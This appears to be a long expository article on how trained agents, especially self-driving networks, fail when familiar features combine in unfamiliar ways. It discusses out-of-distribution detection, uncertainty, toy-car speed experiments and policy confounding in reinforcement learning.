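# When familiar features combine in unfamiliar ways: trained agents outside their past experience

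## What it means for a situation to be familiar in its parts and new as a whole

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, for example to steer a car, move a robot arm or play a video game. A trained agent learns its rule for picking actions either by imitating recorded human behaviour or by trying actions and adjusting to a numerical reward. The rule tends to work in situations like those in its training data, and much research studies what happens in other situations. One kind of new situation is easy to miss because the agent can recognise every part of it. But the parts have never occurred together in the agent's experience, and no behaviour it has learned clearly fits.

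The standard example is driving far above the speeds in the training data. The road, the car and the signs are the same as before, but a fast car has to begin its turns earlier and brake from further away. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes two odder cases from ordinary traffic, both involving Tesla cars. In one, a car behind a truck transporting traffic lights detected a stream of lights and disengaged its autopilot. In the other, a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard made cars brake unnecessarily. The detection software arguably made no mistake in either case, since the objects were traffic lights and a stop sign. The cars failed to account for how being on a truck or a billboard changed what those objects meant.

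### Policies, features and the training distribution

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In some state, a driving policy might assign 0.97 to holding its speed and 0.03 to braking. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training changes until the outputs score well on the training data. A trained network returns an output for any input of the right format. It has no option to abstain on inputs unlike anything in its training unless its designers add one.

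A feature is a property of the situation that the network can detect, such as the road type, the car's speed or the speed limit. The network represents each feature as a pattern of numbers, which may not match any property that people have a name for. The examples below optimistically assume that the patterns do match such properties.

The training distribution is the process that produced the training data, described by the probability of each thing it can produce, such as a motorway, rain, or rain on a motorway. If a company records careful drivers, driving at 50 km/h in a 50 zone will be very common and driving at 100 km/h there will be almost impossible. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls a problem in-distribution when the process behind the training examples is indistinguishable from the process behind the test examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD)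 otherwise. A single situation is OOD if it is very unlikely under the training process. Being absent from the training data is not enough, because no two camera frames are identical and every moment of driving would count as new.

The definition doesn't specify how unlikely a situation must be to count as OOD, or which distribution to use. The choice of distribution depends on the application, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. The definition also leaves out the agent. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the perfect OOD monitor as a function that returns 0 for every input from the training distribution and 1 for every other input, with no reference to the network being monitored. Whether a situation is OOD therefore depends on the data and the situation, and doesn't determine whether a particular network can handle it.

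### New values and new combinations

The speed example conflates two cases. Suppose training only included speeds up to 130 km/h and the car now does 200 on a motorway. The speed itself is a new value, and anyone who compared the speedometer with the training records would notice. Now suppose the car does 100 in a 50 zone. The training data contain plenty of driving at 100 and plenty of 50 zones, but never the two at once, so only the combination is new.

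Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization in Decision Making with Conditional Diffusion Models*, formally define the second case as "out-of-combination". They describe a state by a list of basic elements, z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and call the set of lists with nonzero probability the support. In an out-of-combination problem, every element has occurred somewhere in training, but the lists at test time can fall outside the training support. Their driving example is a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles. Training covers only two of the sixteen ways to fill the four places, all cars and all bicycles, and the test uses mixed traffic.

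A new combination of familiar features differs from a change in how often those features occur. If one drive in twenty was wet in training and one in two is wet in deployment, the distribution has shifted, but the agent has met wet roads before, and more data of the same sort would help it. An agent trained only on all-car and all-bicycle traffic has never met a roundabout with both, and more of the same data would not include one.

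In their survey, Kirk and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a policy trained in simulated worlds. In training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that appeared in training only separately, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside the training ranges.

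The survey also defines combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the case where the test point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. The two definitions do not quite agree. The training points here form an L, and their convex hull cuts across the open corner, leaving (0.5, 0.5) outside. Likewise, lawful driving fills a narrow diagonal strip of (limit, speed) pairs, and driving at 100 in a 50 zone lies well outside it. A new combination can therefore be as far from the training data as a new value, and the word "interpolation" makes it sound safer than it is.

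Whether a situation counts as a new combination of familiar values or as a new value also depends on how one divides it into features. If "speed minus limit" is a feature, driving at 100 in a 50 zone gives it a new value, +50, because careful drivers hardly exceed zero. A network that computes something like that difference receives an extreme number, while one that handles road and speed separately does not. Duan and colleagues concede a similar difficulty with their elements when they ask whether a motorbike would count as a bike.

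New combinations are also very common. Ten features with five values each allow 9,765,625 combinations, and no training set covers more than a fraction of what can occur on a real road. Most of these gaps are harmless. A yellow lorry in fog next to a petrol station may never have occurred in training, but the right way to drive past it is no different. The combination matters when the right action depends on the features jointly, as it does for speed and road, or for a stop sign and what it is attached to.

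Researchers working on driving often call the troublesome cases semantic anomalies. Elhafsi and colleagues define these as inputs that are out of distribution for the system as a whole and arise from odd combinations of observations that are each in-distribution. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, instead call a scene anomalous if the relation between two of its objects breaks the rules expected of a road. When a truck carries a traffic light, for example, both objects are ordinary, but the relation "carried on" breaks the rules. This definition is close to the statistical one but not identical. The yellow lorry in the fog breaks no rule, however rare it is, and a truck carrying traffic lights is still anomalous even if the training data contain one.

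Hand-written rules can also have this weakness, because a programmer can fail to foresee a combination just as a data set can fail to include it. Elhafsi and colleagues staged stop signs on billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights in a simulator, where the planner used hand-written rules and an object detector to decide when to stop. It stopped the car in the middle of junctions and on the motorway.

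### A pair can be odd when neither number is

An example with invented numbers best shows the difference between single-feature and joint probability. Suppose someone records the speed limit and the car's speed at many moments of ordinary driving. Both average 70 km/h, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 25 km/h. Their correlation ρ is 0.95, where 1 would mean that the limit determines the speed exactly.

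When the car is doing 100 in a 50 zone, the limit is 20 below average (z₁ = −0.8 standard deviations) and the speed is 30 above average (z₂ = 1.2). If both are normally distributed, the limit is 50 or lower about one-fifth of the time, and the speed is 100 or higher about one-ninth of the time. Neither value is unusual enough to set off an alarm that checks each one separately.

The correlation changes this. In these data a limit of 50 goes with an average speed of 51 km/h, and speeds in such zones scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of only 7.8. A speed of 100 is more than six of those smaller standard deviations too high. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics, puts both facts into one number. For two features its square is

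d² = (z₁² − 2ρ·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The middle term reflects how the two features combine. If they are positively correlated, it reduces the distance when both deviate in the same direction and increases it when they deviate in opposite directions. Here the numerator is 0.64 + 1.824 + 1.44 = 3.904, the denominator is 0.0975, and d² is about 40. Under a normal distribution, the share of pairs at least this far out is e^(−d²/2), or about 2 in a billion. With no correlation, d² would be 2.08, and more than a third of pairs would lie at least as far out.

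When a car is doing 160 where the limit is 130, each number is more extreme on its own than in the first pair. The limit is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean and the speed is 3.6, and a speed of 160 or more occurs only about once in 6,000 moments. But both deviate in the same direction, so the squared distance is about 24, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 7 in a million. That is still very rare, but more than three thousand times as common as the first pair. A check on single features would wrongly rank this situation as the more unusual of the two.

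The exact tail probabilities are not very reliable, because speed limits come in steps, real speeds do not follow a bell curve, and no data set could confirm a figure of 2 in a billion. Their ranking is robust. The example also works only if the calculation includes both the speed and the speed limit. Without the limit, the car doing 100 in the 50 zone would look like any other car doing 100.

### Recognising a situation and knowing what to do

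An agent in such a situation could judge separately whether it recognises the situation and whether it knows what to do. The first judgement concerns the input and the second the policy, and engineers measure them differently.

The usual measures of how familiar an input is are density and distance. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) describes density-based methods as fitting a probability model to the training data and flagging inputs from its thin regions, and distance-based methods as flagging inputs that lie far from the centres of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a popular choice for distance-based methods, though engineers seldom apply it to quantities like speed and limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the common method for a network that sorts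 images into classes, which is to take the numbers in the layer just before the output, find the centre of each class in the training data, and score a new image by its distance from the nearest centre. The method flags the image if its score passes a threshold.

One measure for the policy is the entropy of its action distribution, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is low when one action has nearly all the probability and high when several share it. If brake, hold and accelerate have probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11; if each has a probability of one third, it is 1.10, the maximum for three actions. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed using entropy to detect new situations. They reasoned that training lowers entropy in the states a policy visits, so high entropy should indicate an unvisited state.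 But training does not push entropy up in unvisited states, and the signal proved unreliable for their fully trained policies.

Another measure is how much several networks disagree when they are trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks agree where the data determine the answer and diverge elsewhere, because each generalizes differently. This measure also works for networks that output only a steering angle, without probabilities.

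Two judgements with two answers each make four cases:

| | Sure what to do | Unsure what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the situation** | Following another car at 50 km/h in a 50 zone | A light turns amber at a distance from which some drivers in the data braked and others drove on |
| **Does not recognise it** | A stop sign on a billboard, for which the policy brakes hard | Water across the whole road, with the networks split between driving on and stopping |

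The agent is unsure at both the amber light and the flooded road, but for different reasons. The training data include many examples of amber lights, with both stopping and driving on as responses. Each of the several networks would therefore assign a probability near 50% to each response, so entropy is high and disagreement is low. The training data have no examples of the flooded road, so one network may assign nearly all its probability to driving on and another nearly all to stopping. Each network then has low entropy, but the disagreement between them is large.

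Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the world, and the second epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. The usual test is whether the uncertainty, in the words of the most-cited definition of the epistemic kind, "can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman add in the standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), that neither label is absolute, because changing what the learner observes can turn one kind into the other. For example, a sensor that measured how slippery the road was might explain why only some drivers braked at the amber light.

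According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty is sure to disappear only in the limit of infinite data, and only if those data cover the input space. That coverage matters a great deal for new combinations. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data removes. It argues that some epistemic uncertainty survives any quantity of data from the same source but disappears with a single sample from another. It proposes two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, one that more of the same data would reduce and one that only data from a different source would. The car in the 50 zone fits the second kind well. A million more hours of careful driving would contain almost nothing about how to steer through a town at 100, while one afternoon on a closed track with a town layout would contain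 a lot. For new combinations, the amount of data is therefore a poor guide to what an agent has yet to learn, and the objection to the textbook definition seems right.

The billboard is the most worrying case in the table, because the policy there is both confident and wrong. Li and colleagues explain how this happens in image classifiers. Training rewards a network only for learning whatever separates the classes in the data. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may therefore label a dog a truck with high confidence, if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. Its confidence reflects which label fits best, not whether the image came from the training distribution, which it was never trained to judge. The same argument applies to policies, because they choose among actions in the same way that classifiers choose among labels.

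Familiar parts make the problem worse. If speed and road always matched in training, a network could steer well by using the road alone. Kirk and colleagues point out more generally that a policy cannot learn that two factors vary independently if they always vary together in its training. At 100 in a 50 zone, such a network would encounter a road it has met thousands of times and steer with full confidence, but with timing suited to half the speed. Comparing several networks may not help, because they all trained on the same data and may have learned the same shortcut. The first judgement can fail together with the second. If the agent checks its features one at a time, or if its internal features do not register the mismatch, the situation passes as familiar and ends up in the top left cell of the table, next to ordinary driving.

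Duan and colleagues saw something like this in their simulated roundabout. They trained an agent with a standard method that learns from recorded driving to estimate future reward. When the agent faced mixed traffic it had never met, its estimates stayed close to those for its training traffic, whether or not the run ended well. This result comes from one method in one simulator, but it shows that an agent's estimate of its prospects can stay steady even when its actual prospects change.

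An unrecognised situation does not always call for an unusual action. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, compiled 112 unusual driving scenarios, 42 of them from documented incidents, and paired each with an appropriate and an inappropriate response. A car should keep driving past a stop sign on a billboard, but it should stop at a water-filled fire hose across the lane, which looks much like flat debris, and wait for someone to wave it through. If a policy confidently drove on in both scenes, neither its confidence nor the strangeness of the scene would show which decision was wrong.

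## Driving at speeds not seen in training: what the experiments found

Speed is easier to study than odd scenes such as a truck carrying traffic lights, which are hard to stage and repeat. An experimenter can keep the car, the track and the lighting the same and change only how fast the car goes. A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia did this with toy cars in 2022. Each of their networks trained at one of two speeds and crashed far more often at the other, even when the other was slower.

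### Why the same view can call for different actions

After a bend appears in its camera, a car keeps travelling while the network computes a command and the steering motor moves the wheels. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) explain in *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving* that the decision to turn therefore has to come delay × speed metres before the turn itself.

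The track was 17 metres long. The slow laps averaged 24.25 seconds and the fast ones 14.85, or 0.70 and 1.14 metres per second. Nobody measured the whole delay, but if it was 0.2 seconds, the slow car had to start responding 14 cm before a bend and the fast car 23 cm before it. In the 9 cm between those points, the right command was "turn" for the fast car and "straight on" for the slow one, although both cameras showed the same walls. A longer delay has the same effect as a higher speed. With a delay of 0.33 seconds, the slow car would also have to respond 23 cm ahead.

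Braking is more sensitive to speed than steering is. Suppose a full-size car on a dry, level road needs t = 1 second before its brakes take hold, and then decelerates at a = 7 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), the stopping distance is 33 + 79, or about 113 metres. At 200 km/h (55.6 m/s), it is 56 + 220, or 276 metres. A policy that had only learned where to brake at 120 km/h would react 163 metres too late at 200 km/h, and the car would still be doing about 172 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

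Delays in current driving networks are often longer than 0.2 seconds. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a median delay of 1.50 seconds for the model DriveVA on a real vehicle, including the time to get images in and plans out. In that time a car travels 21 metres at 50 km/h and 50 metres at 120 km/h. The computing time alone was within the test's 1.2-second limit. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists computing delays ranging from 10.5 seconds for the slow mode of an earlier system, AutoVLA, to 37 milliseconds for its own system. At 100 km/h, a car travels 292 metres during the longest of these delays and 1 metre during the shortest. A more accurate network does not necessarily help. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that sharper images make small objects easier to recognise but take longer to process.

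### Four networks on a toy track

Roosild's master's thesis, *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift* (2022), describes the speed experiment, which the 2023 preprint also reports. The car was a Donkey Car, a 1:10 scale model with a small on-board computer and a wide-angle camera taking 20 images a second. It drove counter-clockwise on a walled track 60 to 80 cm wide. The networks were end-to-end, meaning they turned camera images directly into a steering command. They did not control speed, which the experimenter held steady by adjusting the throttle until the lap times matched the intended times.

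People first drove the car with a gamepad, whose stick mostly produced full left, full right or straight steering, especially in fast laps. The fast and slow data might therefore have differed because of how people used the stick. To avoid this, Roosild trained a "teacher" network on driving at several speeds and used its laps as the training data. After he removed the moments when the car touched a wall, 19,250 fast images and 20,304 slow ones remained. Each network under test learned to imitate the teacher at one of the two speeds, using either the latest image or the last three.

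Roosild tested the networks in two ways. In the open-loop test, he ran them on recorded images and averaged the difference between their steering values and the teacher's. In the closed-loop test, the networks drove the car for two trials of ten laps at each speed, and he counted interventions, the times when the car hit a wall and could not continue.

| Network | Trained at | Tested at | Open-loop error | Interventions in 20 laps |
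|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | Fast | Fast | 0.0237 | 2 |
| Single-frame | Fast | Slow | 0.0266 | 16 |
| Single-frame | Slow | Slow | 0.0232 | 0 |
| Single-frame | Slow | Fast | 0.0473 | 10 |
| Three-frame | Fast | Fast | 0.0612 | 8 |
| Three-frame | Fast | Slow | 0.0614 | 19 |
| Three-frame | Slow | Slow | 0.0888 | 0 |
| Three-frame | Slow | Fast | 0.1298 | 20 |

The fast-trained networks had almost as low an open-loop error on recorded slow laps as on their own data, but they failed on most slow laps when driving on the track. Open-loop error also does not rank the networks correctly. The slow-trained three-frame network had an error of 0.0888 at its own speed and never needed help, while the fast-trained single-frame network had a lower error of 0.0266 on slow data but needed help 16 times.

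Roosild attributes the low errors on slow data to a coincidence. All the networks tended to steer too little, and slow driving needs less steering, so part of the error cancelled out. Tests on recorded data also don't show the consequences of a mistake. Each image comes from wherever the teacher drove, so if a network turns early in one frame, the car is no closer to the inner wall in the next. Late commands aren't penalized either, because the score doesn't depend on when a command arrives.

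Open-loop scores can still mislead for much larger systems. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driving system, to driving in reconstructed scenes. In one family of variants, the variant with the lowest open-loop error added the most at-fault failures when it actually drove. It had simply trained longer on recorded driving, so the problem is not limited to speed.

The preprint repeats all of the thesis's counts and errors but labels the counts as collisions per ten laps. The thesis is more likely to be right. It describes two ten-lap trials in which a stuck car went back to the start of a new lap, which allows at most 20 interventions in 20 laps, and the worst network needed exactly 20. If the preprint's label were correct, every failure rate would double, but the networks' ranking would stay the same.

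Even the smallest of the four gaps would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the laps were independent, but laps by the same network hardly are. Each network in the driving test also came from a single training run, whereas the open-loop errors are averages over five runs.

The three-frame networks also drove worse than the single-frame networks when both were trained and tested at high speed, needing 8 interventions against 2. In their replies to the reviewers of the journal version, the authors suggest that three images take longer to process and that about 20,000 training examples were probably too few for an input three times as large. The comparison between the two designs is therefore weak evidence about whether seeing motion helps a network in general.

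### Task shift and input shift

Tampuu and colleagues distinguish two problems a new speed can cause: a task shift, where the right command for a given image changes, and an input shift, where the images themselves change. They argue that single-frame networks face only the task shift, because one image looks nearly the same at either speed. In their sample photographs, doubling the speed makes the image very slightly foggier in turns and makes no visible difference on straights. A three-frame network faces both shifts, because a faster car moves further between frames. The average squared difference in pixel values between consecutive images was 22.4 in the slow data and 38.2 in the fast data.

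The crashes matched what the delay calculation predicts. Networks trained at low speed turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall, while networks trained at high speed turned too early at low speed and hit the inner wall. Each network had trained at only one speed, so the other speed was a new value. But a single-frame network has no feature for speed. According to the paper, nothing in its input was unfamiliar, and no check on that input could have raised an alarm.

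The teacher complicates this account, because it was a single-frame network too. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so if images contain no trace of speed, the teacher gave the same command for the same image at both speeds. The slow and fast data would then differ only in which images they contain. A fast car drifts wider in bends, so the fast data would include more views from near the outer wall and fewer from near the inner one. A network trained on them would have few examples of recovering from the positions that a slow car gets into, and this input shift would lead to the same crashes. Alternatively, the teacher may have picked up the speed from the slight blur in turns, in which case single images do carry information about speed.

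The teacher also drove well enough at both speeds to supply the data. Roosild notes that the first 2,000 frames of each set show flawless driving. According to the preprint, a single-frame network trained at many speeds can only learn the average of what each speed requires. That average was apparently good enough on this track.

The delay × speed calculation still holds. But the experiment is stronger evidence that a new speed makes such networks fail than of why they fail. To find out why, one could give a slow-trained and a fast-trained network the same images, taken from positions that both data sets cover well. Their commands should differ if the cause is a task shift, and nearly agree if it is a difference in positions.

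### Why a network may never learn to read speed

Three images make speed available to a network, but training may give it no reason to use it. Tampuu and colleagues imagine a network trained on a car that always does 50 km/h on straights and 25 km/h in bends. The right steering depends on both scene and speed:

steering = g(scene, speed)

In these data, however, the scene determines the speed, so speed = h(scene). Substituting gives

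steering = g(scene, h(scene))

which depends on the scene alone, so the training error cannot tell a network that ignores speed from one that reads it.

If the car enters a bend at 50 km/h, a new combination of familiar values, the network should decide 2.8 metres ahead, given the same assumed delay of 0.2 seconds. A network that had learned to respond only to the scene would decide 1.4 metres ahead. The Tartu group reasoned about this case but did not test it. Their experiments used a speed the network had never trained at, which is an easier change to detect.

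### What happened inside the three-frame networks

Roosild also checked whether the new speed changed the networks' internal activity. For each input, he recorded the outputs of the 256 units in the second-to-last layer. He sorted roughly half of the recordings from the speed each network was trained on into three clusters, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from each remaining input to the nearest cluster centre. For the fast-trained network, the average distance was 16.1 for fast-speed images left out of the clustering and 100.4 for slow-speed images. For the slow-trained network, the average was 16.6 for left-out slow-speed images and 65.9 for fast-speed images.

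Researchers often summarize such results with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Roosild's distances gave 0.9998. A simpler statistic, the skewness of the activity (how lopsided its distribution is), did not reliably separate the speeds.

The preprint used a different measure, the average distance to the five nearest training examples. Its best version gave an AUROC of 0.83 for fast-trained networks and 0.91 for slow-trained ones, and AUROCs across all versions ranged from 0.718 to 0.932. This measure still distinguishes the speeds, but at 0.83 it puts about one pair in six in the wrong order. Roosild pooled his networks into a single curve, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the near-perfect result seems to depend heavily on the choice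 of distance measure.

The slow and fast laps may also have differed in lighting or blur. To rule this out, Roosild simulated faster driving by dropping every second frame from the slow recordings. This leaves each remaining image unchanged and only enlarges the steps between them. The distances were 17 at the known speed and 66 at the simulated one, with an AUROC of 1.0.

After a reviewer asked for the results, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild redid this test for the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, which the journal *Sensors* published in 2024. They reasoned that AUROC was unsuitable because each artificial sequence has a partner in the original data, so they reported a Wilcoxon rank-sum test instead, with p below 10⁻²⁰ in every case. But the rank-sum test also assumes independent samples, and its statistic is a rescaled AUROC. The Wilcoxon test for paired data is the signed-rank test,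 so they either used the wrong test or reported it under the wrong name. With thousands of frames, even a small effect can give a tiny p-value, so Roosild's distances are better evidence that the effect is large.

Internal activity can change a lot without steering getting much worse. With the artificial data, Roosild found that open-loop error rose about 8 per cent, from 0.071 at the known speed to 0.077 at the new one. With real recordings, the average error of the three-frame networks rose about 26 per cent, from 0.0754 to 0.0947. Larger steps between images probably account for only part of the increase. The two speeds produced clearly different internal activity in these networks, but this did not make them steer correctly, because nothing in their training had linked a change in speed to a change in steering.

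### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the network the car's speed as an extra input. It can then learn different commands for the same view, which removes the task shift. But a speed outside the training range is an unfamiliar input, and the network has not learned the right response to it. The extra input also doesn't help with the data from 50 km/h straights and 25 km/h bends, where a network can ignore the speed input as easily as it can ignore the motion between images. The journal version also mentions the risk of the inertia problem, in which a network that imitates drivers and receives the car's current speed can learn to maintain that speed, so a stopped car stays stopped.

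Alternatively, the network can choose speed and steering together. The two match as long as the car drives at the chosen speed, but engineers often cap the speed in road tests for safety, and the steering is then meant for a faster car. The Tartu group had tested networks on a full-size car at 0.5 to 0.8 times the human driver's speed, and they came to suspect that testing at reduced speed can make a good network look bad. A network that gives a probability for every pair of speed and steering could avoid this mismatch, because engineers could pick the most likely pair below the cap. It would still need examples of slow driving in the same places, which are hard to collect on public roads because driving unusually slowly disturbs traffic and is illegal in some countries.

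Many systems output a path for the car to follow and leave the steering to a separate controller. In ordinary driving, the best path changes little with speed, so most of the task shift disappears. The input shift remains for any network that uses several images. The car also moves while the network computes the path, so the controller has to correct for that distance.

The group tested one remedy on the track, for delay rather than for speed. Uduste (2022) studied the problem in a second master's thesis, *Effect of Delays/Lag and Fighting it in Self-driving Neural Networks*, and the preprint gives the results. The remedy shifts the labels so that the network learns to match each image with the command the human gave a little later. If computing takes 50 milliseconds, a command meant for 50 milliseconds after the image arrives on time.

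The training laps for this test averaged 8.33 seconds, about 2 metres per second. An ordinary network stayed within a margin of that pace with computing delays of 24 and 49 milliseconds, but not 74. A network with labels shifted by 50 milliseconds also kept the pace at 74, and one with labels shifted by 150 kept it at 99 and 124. (According to the preprint's text, a 100-millisecond shift also worked at a delay of 99, but the lap time there was 9.4 seconds, outside the margin, and the journal version corrects the claim.) The 50-millisecond shift also produced the fastest laps, at 7.4 seconds compared with 8.5 without a shift.

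The label shift has to fit the delay. With labels shifted by 100 milliseconds and a delay of only 24, the car could not complete a clean lap at any speed. The added delay also reduced how often the network issued commands, so the test cannot fully separate the effects of late commands from those of infrequent ones. Shifting labels also does not prepare a network for a new speed. At 2 metres per second, a shift of 150 milliseconds moves the decision about 30 cm forward along the track. At half that speed, the car covers only 15 cm in the same time and would turn 15 cm too early. If anything, a longer shift makes the network more dependent on its training speed.

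### From toy cars to larger ones

These driving results all come from toy cars on one track, driven in one direction, and the speed study compared only two speeds. The authors told a reviewer that these were equivalent to 25 and 40 km/h for a real car, so neither is close to motorway driving. The conversion multiplies lengths and speeds by ten, which preserves the timing but not the forces. Sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, where r is the radius, so it also grows tenfold. The experiments are therefore more informative about delay than about grip, and grip matters much more at 200 km/h.

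Recent work has mostly studied a related change, in the vehicle itself. A heavier car or different tyres also change what a command does while the view stays the same. *MVAdapt* (2026) notes that most research on end-to-end driving assumes a fixed vehicle and that generalisation across vehicle dynamics "remains largely unaddressed". Two proposals put the car's mechanics into a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) models the car's own motion separately from its surroundings, and reports better driving than existing methods when the vehicle's parameters change. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) adds a physical model of sideways motion and tyre forces, so that one system can drive anything from a microcar to a bus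 without retraining. Both designs make predictions depend on the vehicle's dynamics, a dependence that may never show up in driving data from a single car.

A simulated test at higher speeds gave a much better result than the toy cars did. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on about 35 hours of simulated city driving in Parma, at an average of 6.36 m/s (23 km/h). Its input is a top-down image whose pixel values encode the speed limit and the speeds of all vehicles. They tested it on motorways and unfamiliar city streets at speeds up to 90 km/h, about five standard deviations above the training average. It collided in 2.75 per cent of these episodes, compared with 3.75 per cent in familiar settings, and also left the road less often.

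This does not contradict the Tartu results. The planner receives its speed as an input, while the single-frame networks did not. The simulator also computes and applies each command within the same time step, so the car travels no extra distance while a command is being computed. Ceresini and colleagues point out that motorways have fewer junctions and fewer sharp turns. Their scores combine motorways with new city streets, so the effect of speed alone is unknown. The 2.75 per cent rate must come from some count other than the 100 test episodes they describe, since 100 episodes can only give whole percentages.

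In the videos, the planner has more trouble staying in the middle of the lane at motorway speeds. The researchers suggest that this is partly due to unfamiliar vehicle dynamics and partly to greater sensitivity to small steering errors. A steering error that changes the curvature of the path by δ moves the car sideways by about ½·δ·v²·t² after t seconds, so at 90 km/h the same error moves it about 15 times as far in the same time as at the average training speed.

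Braking would be a harder test for the planner. It can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so a car travelling at 90 km/h needs 104 metres to stop. The planner's view reaches only 96 metres ahead, so the car could not stop in time for a stationary obstacle at that distance, even if the planner braked at once.

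## The view that skill ends where practised situations end

The networks in the toy cars drove much better at the speed they had practised than at another speed. On one view, trained agents generally behave this way because their skill does not extend beyond the situations they have practised, even to new situations made up entirely of familiar parts. If so, a high score in familiar situations shows only that training found something that works in them.

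The case for this view starts with how agents are trained. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so its own actions determine which situations it meets. As it improves, it settles on a few routes and rarely sees anything else. Training rewards whatever works on those routes, so the agent may learn to rely on a feature that predicts the right action only there.

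### How an agent can lose a rule it had learned

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this problem policy confounding. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. Here the policy is the common cause, because it determines which features occur together. Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal.

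At the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal, which does not appear again. It earns +1 for reaching the goal of that colour and −1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 for every step. The network receives the agent's location and recent observations, so it can use the signal later.

Early in training, the agent wanders. It can be in the upper or lower part of the maze after either signal, so only the signal shows which goal is right. The penalty for each step then pushes it towards the shortest paths, and it learns to move up after green and down after purple. Being in the upper part then always means that the signal was green. After the first move, a network that uses only the agent's location makes no extra mistakes, so nothing in the training data maintains its use of the signal.

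To test the agents, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green and slipped down is now on the lower path, where it has previously been only after seeing purple. If it goes by location alone, it walks to the purple goal and loses a point.

The formal definition compares two rewards. Write Φ(s) for the part of the situation that the network uses. There is policy confounding if, for some situation and action,

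R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for predictions of the next situation. The left side is the reward when the agent's own policy π led it there. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) directly, whatever came before. If Φ(s) is "at the green goal", the left side is +1, because this agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

The researchers also checked whether the network ignored the signal. They swapped green for purple in its input and measured how much its action probabilities changed in each cell. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a large effect in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps it had no effect there and mattered only at the start, so the agent had learned the general rule and then lost it with further training.

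A green signal in the lower part of the maze is therefore a new combination only relative to recent practice, since the agent had met it early on. How long an algorithm keeps old experience matters. The agents that failed used PPO, which learns only from what the current policy does. Agents using DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 experiences but got worse when it held 10,000. Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the loss. Random actions did not help in another maze, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

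The earlier example of a car that always drives at 50 km/h on straight roads has the same structure, except that human drivers created the link between scene and speed, while in the maze the agent's own habit creates it. The paper makes no claim about how common the problem is outside such toy worlds. The maze also fits a rival view, that an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong aim, because the agent still walks to a goal without difficulty.

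### Changing where the agent starts

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharper failure in a harder task, the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, scores the first time it covers each one, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. In the training version, every game starts the same way and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so one memorised route can work every time.

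The researchers built a copy of the game that they could edit. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They then filled in one segment before the game began. Although this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level and changed nothing else from training, its reward fell by a factor of about ten. In further tests, they filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. The agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without filling in any segments itself.

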